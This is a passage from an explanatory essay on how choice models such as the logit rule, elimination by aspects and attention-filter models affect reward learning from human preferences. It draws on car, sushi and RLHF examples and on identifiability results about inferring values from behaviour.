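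Xu and colleagues also trained a real reward model, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose the more informative answers about 70 percent of the time on menus of either size.

| Each training menu | Accuracy on new pairs | Which answers usually scored higher |
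|---|---|---|
| One GPT-3.5 answer, one GPT-4 answer | about 70% | GPT-4's |
| One GPT-3.5 answer, three GPT-4 answers | below 50% | GPT-3.5's |

The logit rule implies this reversal. The three GPT-4 answers divide 70 percent of the choices, so each gets about 23 percent, less than the single GPT-3.5 answer's 30 percent. The experiment used only one question and no human annotators, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it matters.

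Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice from a larger menu into several pairwise choices. That doesn't help if the chosen message counts as beating each of the others. In the menu with shares of 30, 30 and 40 percent, the less popular message would beat each popular one by 40 to 30, and the learner would make the same mistake. Asking for a full ranking would help, because people who like the popular kind would put both of its messages above the third.

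Near-copies can cause problems even with pairs if a method treats a message's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the chatbot produces it. Xu and colleagues show that one such method, inclusive learning, matches the 60 to 40 split when there are ten possible messages of each kind. If there are a hundred messages of the less popular kind instead, the chatbot produces the popular kind only 13 percent of the time. The method would tend to favour long answers because they can be worded in more ways than short ones. Pitis describes a similar problem for any system that picks its output by the logit rule. Ten paraphrases of one response lower the chance of picking a single different one, just as ten Beethoven recordings lowered the chance of picking the Debussy.

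An inferior copy of another option does worst on a larger menu. If someone chooses by elimination by aspects from A+, its inferior copy A, and B, and picks A by mistake in 5 percent of the cases where they would have taken A+, A gets only 2.6 percent of the choices. From that menu alone, a logit learner would give A a reward of −2.9 and B a reward of 0, although the person likes A and B equally.

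### What pairs reveal and what needs larger menus

Choices between pairs can reveal some of the overlap between options. He and Natenzon prove that if x beats y more often than it beats z, x beats z more often than y does, and y beats z at least half the time, then every moderate utility model must place x closer to y than to z. The figures for A+, A and B meet this condition, so a value learner using such a model can infer from the choices alone that A+ is closer to A than to B. It can also infer the right order of value, with A+ first and the other two tied.

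When all the pairs tie, as with the car and the two buses, a logit learner trained on the pairs correctly gives all three options the same reward, but it learns nothing about overlap. If two of the options are near-copies, the overlap shows up only when all three are offered together, where each near-copy gets about a quarter of the choices and the rival gets half. A logit learner trained only on those choices will underrate the near-copies by about 0.69 relative to the rival. One trained on the pairs as well can't fit both sets of choices, which at least shows that something is wrong with the model.

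*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for Thurstone's model with correlated normal errors. With three options, the model has two differences in average utility and three measures of spread, but the overall scale has no effect, so four unknowns remain. Choices between pairs give only three probabilities, which can't determine four unknowns, and the problem remains with more options. Rankings of three options at a time do determine them. The number of rankings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and the paper shows that no method can do much better.

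The models were tested by predicting a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. In simulated data with equal average utilities and strong correlations, logit and the correlated model trained on pairs were right half the time, no better than guessing. The correlated model trained on choices among three options was right 79 percent of the time. Gains were much smaller on real data about films, jokes and sushi. Accuracy rose from 66 to 68 percent on one set of sushi rankings and hardly changed for films. The correlated model trained on pairs did worse than logit on every real data set.

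Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The goal was to please as many people as possible with two kinds of sushi. The menu chosen using logit had two kinds of tuna, while the one chosen using the correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which tuna lovers tend to dislike, so more people found their favourite on it. These correlations describe how tastes vary across a population, so they don't show that any one person responds to shared features.

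Some recent methods collect choices from larger menus but keep the logit rule. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses this rule to train language models on choices among several responses. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds the option of rejecting every response. It calls IIA a tolerable approximation in that setting but acknowledges that correlated responses need a richer model. In robotics, *Less is More*, cited in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), adjusts the Boltzmann model to account for similar options.

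None of these recent papers uses elimination by aspects as its observation model. In July 2026, Pitis proposed grouping similar responses in a nested logit and wrote that, as far as Pitis knew, RLHF with nested or cross-nested preferences was an open direction. The closest precedent may still be the program Görür and colleagues published in 2006, which inferred shared aspects from paired choices but recovered them poorly.

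## Whether aspect weights can stand for values

If the logit rule misleads a value learner when options overlap, elimination by aspects seems an obvious replacement. The argument for it goes like this:

1. People's choices depend on what the options have in common.
2. A learner that ignores this misjudges what people value.
3. Elimination by aspects captures the dependence.
4. So the learner should assume that people eliminate by aspects, and invert that model to find their values.

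The conclusion also requires the assumption that something in the model measures value. The aspect weights are the obvious candidate, but Tversky introduced them to predict which aspect a person will select next. Kohli and Jedidi point out that the model doesn't assume people choose in order to maximise utility.

### How far the premises go

The evidence that overlap affects individual choices is modest. It comes mainly from Tversky's gambles and college applicants, since a mix of fixed tastes could explain much of the pooled data. But elimination by aspects includes the logit rule as a special case, so a learner that finds no sign that overlap matters can set the shared weights to zero. The weak evidence therefore suggests that the gains from switching from logit to elimination by aspects would be small, but it is only a minor objection to switching.

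The claim that ignoring overlap leads to misjudged values is partly circular. The errors in the example of answers A, A+ and B count as errors only if the weights measure how good the answers are. But adding a near-copy to the data can also reverse a logit learner's ranking when nobody's preferences have changed, which is a fault on any view of value.

Elimination by aspects captures the similarity effect, but the attraction effect contradicts it. This matters less for a learner trained on pairs, because the attraction effect requires a third option, the decoy. A bigger difficulty is that nested logit and Thurstone's model with correlated errors also capture the similarity effect, so the argument supports using some model of overlap but doesn't favor elimination by aspects. In all three models, the option with the higher utility wins a pair more than half the time, so a learner that has seen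 every pair can infer the order of the values from which option wins the majority in each pair. It needs a specific model to estimate how much the values differ or to predict choices between options that nobody has compared.

### Two readings of the car buyer

The three-car example shows why the meaning of the weights matters. The Ford has the lowest total weight, but the buyer chooses it most often when all three cars are available. The buyer ranks the cars in each state of mind, so we can also work out how often each car comes second and last.

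| Car | Total weight | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus | 14 | .19 | .49 | .32 |
| Infiniti | 15 | .38 | .46 | .16 |
| Ford | 12 | .43 | .05 | .52 |

If a car's value is the sum of its aspect weights, the Infiniti is the best car, and the buyer makes a mistake 62 percent of the time. Elimination is then a shortcut that often leads to the wrong choice, and a system meant to help the buyer should recommend the Infiniti even when the buyer is about to choose the Ford.

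Now suppose that each order of the aspects is a real but temporary preference. The buyer never makes a mistake, because they always get the car they rank highest at that moment. The Ford is the best car more often than either rival, and a system that can ask the buyer on the day of the purchase should do what they say.

A system that has to pick one car in advance has a harder problem, even if it accepts the second reading. The Ford is the most likely to be the buyer's favourite, but it is also their last choice more than half the time. Suppose the best car in each state is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m. On average the Ford is worth .43 + .05m and the Infiniti .38 + .46m, so the Infiniti is the better purchase if m is above about 0.12. The system can't work out m from the buyer's choices, because they show only the ranking in each state.

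The two readings are also closer than they look because, even if preferences really do shift, total weight correctly orders any two cars by which one the buyer prefers in more states of mind. It doesn't measure how much better one car is than the other.

The passing-preference reading seems more natural for choosing a dinner than for buying a car. A diner who fancies pasta eats it within the hour, probably in the same mood, but someone who buys a car after an afternoon of thinking about fuel costs may drive it for ten years.

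### What evidence could decide between them

An experimenter could let people choose, then show them everything the three cars offer and ask whether they want to switch. Many Ford buyers should switch to the Infiniti if they had overlooked things they care about, but they should keep the Ford if they were acting on a passing preference. More time and higher stakes should likewise reduce mistakes without changing passing preferences.

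An experimenter could also lend people each car for a month and ask every morning how satisfied they were and which car they would choose that day. If value is total weight, the Infiniti should get the best ratings whichever car people would choose that morning. If preferences shift, ratings of the Ford should swing between best and worst as their choices change.

Asking two questions in quick succession can show whether a state of mind persists, but this is less useful here because a lapse of attention can also last through both questions.

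Response times can help identify the procedure people use. *The Heuristic Mind*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study that classified people's strategies from their choices and response times. More participants used a simple heuristic when the options had eight attributes than when they had four, and those who tried to combine all eight made many errors. This suggests that people use shortcuts to cope with too much information, which favours the mistake reading for complicated options but doesn't rule out passing preferences for simple ones.

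### How often elimination finds the best option

Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia used simulations to study how often elimination leads to a poor choice if total weight is value. In *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* (2005), they assumed that an option's true value is a weighted sum of yes-or-no attributes, and tested a version of elimination that always uses the attributes in order of weight. This rule was highly effective under a wide range of conditions. When less important attributes could easily outweigh an important one, it did better to count each option's attributes, ignoring their weights, and use elimination only to break ties. *Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?* (2013) confirmed these findings and added that one rule is often right where the other fails.

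Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, explain the good results. List the attributes from most to least important, and suppose x has the first and third while y has the second and third. Counting down the list, x's running total is 1, 1, 2 and y's is 0, 1, 2. Because x is never behind, it is at least as good as y for any weights in that order. To see why, let X_s and Y_s be the running totals after s attributes, and let w_s be the weight of attribute s, with zero after the last one. Then

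U(x) − U(y) = the sum over s of (w_s − w_{s+1}) × (X_s − Y_s)

and neither bracket is ever negative. When one option is never behind any of the others, fixed-order elimination always finds a best option. Baucells and colleagues show that such an option exists surprisingly often, even with ten options and ten attributes. The rule also always succeeds with steeply falling weights such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

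Fixed-order elimination can pick the worse option when the weights are more even. With weights of .40, .35 and .25, an option that has only the first attribute is worth .40 and one that has the other two is worth .60, but fixed-order elimination always picks the option worth .40.

Simple rules did less well when the attributes predicted value imperfectly. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *Regions of rationality*, simulated twenty noisy environments where the task was to choose the best of three options. The rules' average success rates ranged from 43 to 57 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. In a closer comparison of five models, elimination never came first, although it did reasonably well with five weakly correlated attributes. Some of its disadvantage came from turning continuous measurements into yes-or-no attributes.

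None of these simulations tested Tversky's model, in which the order is random. With weights of .50, .30 and .20, a fixed order always picks x over y in the example above, while Tversky's model picks x only 62.5 percent of the time. In the example where the fixed order always fails, Tversky's model picks the better option 60 percent of the time. The success of fixed-order elimination therefore doesn't show that someone who eliminates in a random order usually gets what is best for them.

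A learner can still use these results if it models a person as following a fixed order. Such choices reveal the order of the weights but not their sizes, so the learner can safely rank two options when one is never behind in the running count, and should leave them unranked otherwise. When the order itself is uncertain, the algorithm that Yaman, Walsh and colleagues present in *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* takes a vote among many possible orders instead of committing to one.

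### What the weights leave out

Weights may measure attention instead of value. Suppose a dealer puts up a large sign about fuel costs, which doubles the weight of the Ford's economy features to 24. The Ford's share rises from .43 to .60, and its total weight is now well above the Infiniti's. A learner that equates weight with value would conclude that the buyer now values economy twice as much, though only the sign has changed. People may usually attend to what matters to them, and a learner could observe choices in many showrooms. But it would still have to decide which showroom gives a fair picture, and it couldn't do so from the choices alone.

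A learner also can't infer the weight of a feature that every option has, because shared features cancel out. If all three cars have working brakes, a learner that penalises large weights would give the brakes a weight of zero, and a system that used those weights to design a cheaper car could leave them out. Letting people decline to buy would help, because having no car means having none of the shared features. The learner would then learn that the shared features matter as a group, but to separate the weight of the brakes from that of the seats, it would need a menu with a car that has one but not the other.

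The basic model also includes only desirable aspects. This doesn't make its predictions of choices any worse, but it means the model can't distinguish a poor option from a harmful one. An option with no desirable aspects has a weight of zero, the lowest possible. If all the treatments on a menu do more harm than good, the model will still rank one of them first. Adding "none of these" to the menu again solves the problem, because "causes no harm" can count in its favour.

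### Different values behind the same behaviour

Separating values from attention is a special case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, such as one that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

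The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function, and acting on a guess could turn out very badly. Whatever the system does, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

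- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and plans perfectly.
- The person has the opposite rewards, and always does what they want least.

Each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its opposite. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the strength of every bias, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. The proofs also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

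The two readings of the car buyer are a mild example of this problem. A buyer who has fixed values but makes mistakes can have the same choice probabilities on every menu as a buyer whose preferences shift but who always chooses according to them. Collecting more choices can't distinguish the two, although it solved several of the estimation problems with aspect weights.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests, which means that people must share assumptions beyond a taste for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, will be enough to learn people's values. The tests proposed above for the car buyer depend on one such assumption, that what people choose after seeing all the facts is what they really want. This assumption is reasonable but not entirely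 safe. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds when they heard arguments for the other side.

None of this favours the logit rule over elimination by aspects. A logit learner also makes a normative assumption, that people have fixed values and their inconsistency is noise. This assumption is easier to overlook because, under the logit rule, the option chosen most often always has the highest value.

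### Elimination as a filter on attention

Another approach uses elimination only to determine which options a person considers, and assumes that the person chooses among them according to a stable preference. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) includes a version of this as one example of a broad family of models. One aspect draws the person's attention, with probability proportional to its weight. The person considers every option that has this aspect and picks the one they like best.

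Suppose the car buyer always prefers the Infiniti to the Lexus and the Lexus to the Ford. The features that all three cars share have a weight of 3 and no longer cancel, because a buyer who notices one of them considers every car. The total weight is 31.

| Aspect that draws attention | Weight | Cars considered | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of all three cars | 3 | all | Infiniti |
| Shared luxury features | 13 | Lexus, Infiniti | Infiniti |
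| The Lexus's own style | 1 | Lexus | Lexus |
| The Infiniti's own style | 2 | Infiniti | Infiniti |
| Economy | 12 | Ford | Ford |

The buyer picks the Infiniti with probability 18/31 = .58, the Ford with .39 and the Lexus with .03. Here the weights are unrelated to value. The buyer often picks the Ford because they often notice economy, even though the Ford is their least favourite car.

Shared features play the opposite role from their role in Tversky's model. When only the two luxury cars are available, the buyer considers both 84 percent of the time, so they choose the Infiniti with probability .95 if they prefer it and .11 if they don't. A learner would discover this preference quickly. The Infiniti and the Ford have little in common, so the buyer considers both only 10 percent of the time. They would choose the Infiniti with probability .60 if they preferred it and .50 if they preferred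 the Ford, and a learner that didn't know the attention weights couldn't tell whether taste or attention explained the choices.

Cattaneo and colleagues ask what a learner can infer without knowing how attention works. They assume only that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider any particular set that didn't include it. Under this assumption, if removing b lowers the probability of choosing a, the person must prefer a to b. Every set without b is at least as likely to be considered after the removal, so the lost choices of a must have come from occasions when the person considered both and picked a. If the data show in this way that the person prefers a to b and b to c, the learner can also infer that the person prefers a to c. Nothing else about the preference can be inferred.

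The test requires a violation of regularity, which cannot occur under elimination by aspects but does occur in the attraction effect. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the decoy raised car A's share, so if the students had a common ranking, they preferred A to the decoy. That inference is correct, but the result doesn't show whether they preferred A or B. Choices that fit elimination by aspects reveal no preferences. The car buyer's original choices are compatible with all six rankings of the three cars. For instance, the buyer might like the Lexus best and the Ford least, but consider all three cars only 19 percent of the time, just the Infiniti and the Ford 38 percent of the time, and the Ford alone 43 percent of the time.

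The one-aspect filter has the same limitation. For any fixed order of the aspects, it ranks every option, starting with those that have the top aspect, in order of preference, and then those that have the next. It therefore satisfies regularity too. A learner can recover the preference behind such a filter only if it has some information about the aspects or their weights.

Assuming a specific theory of attention can lead to wrong conclusions about preferences if the theory is wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues describe an online shopper who likes product c best, then a, then b. The shopper uses two search engines on several devices, and the smaller screens often leave c off the list. When all three products are available, the shopper buys a 50 percent of the time, c 35 percent and b 15 percent. An earlier model, which gives each possible set of considered options a fixed strength, fits the shopper's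 choices from every menu perfectly, but the only ranking it allows puts c last. The weaker assumption supports the correct conclusion that the shopper prefers a to b, but no conclusion about c. Cattaneo and colleagues also show that an extra assumption about attention to pairs can reveal considerably more about preferences.

A learner can always infer aspect weights by inverting Tversky's model, but those weights can be read in more than one way. Inverting the two-stage model is meant to recover a stable ranking, which often can't be inferred from choices alone. The learner also has to assume that such a ranking exists, which someone who believes in passing preferences would deny. Kohli and Jedidi's extended model, which screens on shared aspects and then compares overall utilities, falls in between. A learner could treat the utilities as values and the screening as attention, but the weight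 of an aspect such as "ground" might still reflect a real dislike of flying.

Data on what people looked at would help the two-stage learner most. If a website records that a buyer opened the pages for the Infiniti and the Ford and then bought the Ford, the learner doesn't have to infer whether the buyer considered both. An annotator who reads two answers in full before choosing gives the same kind of evidence, as long as they compared the two and didn't stop at the first difference they noticed.
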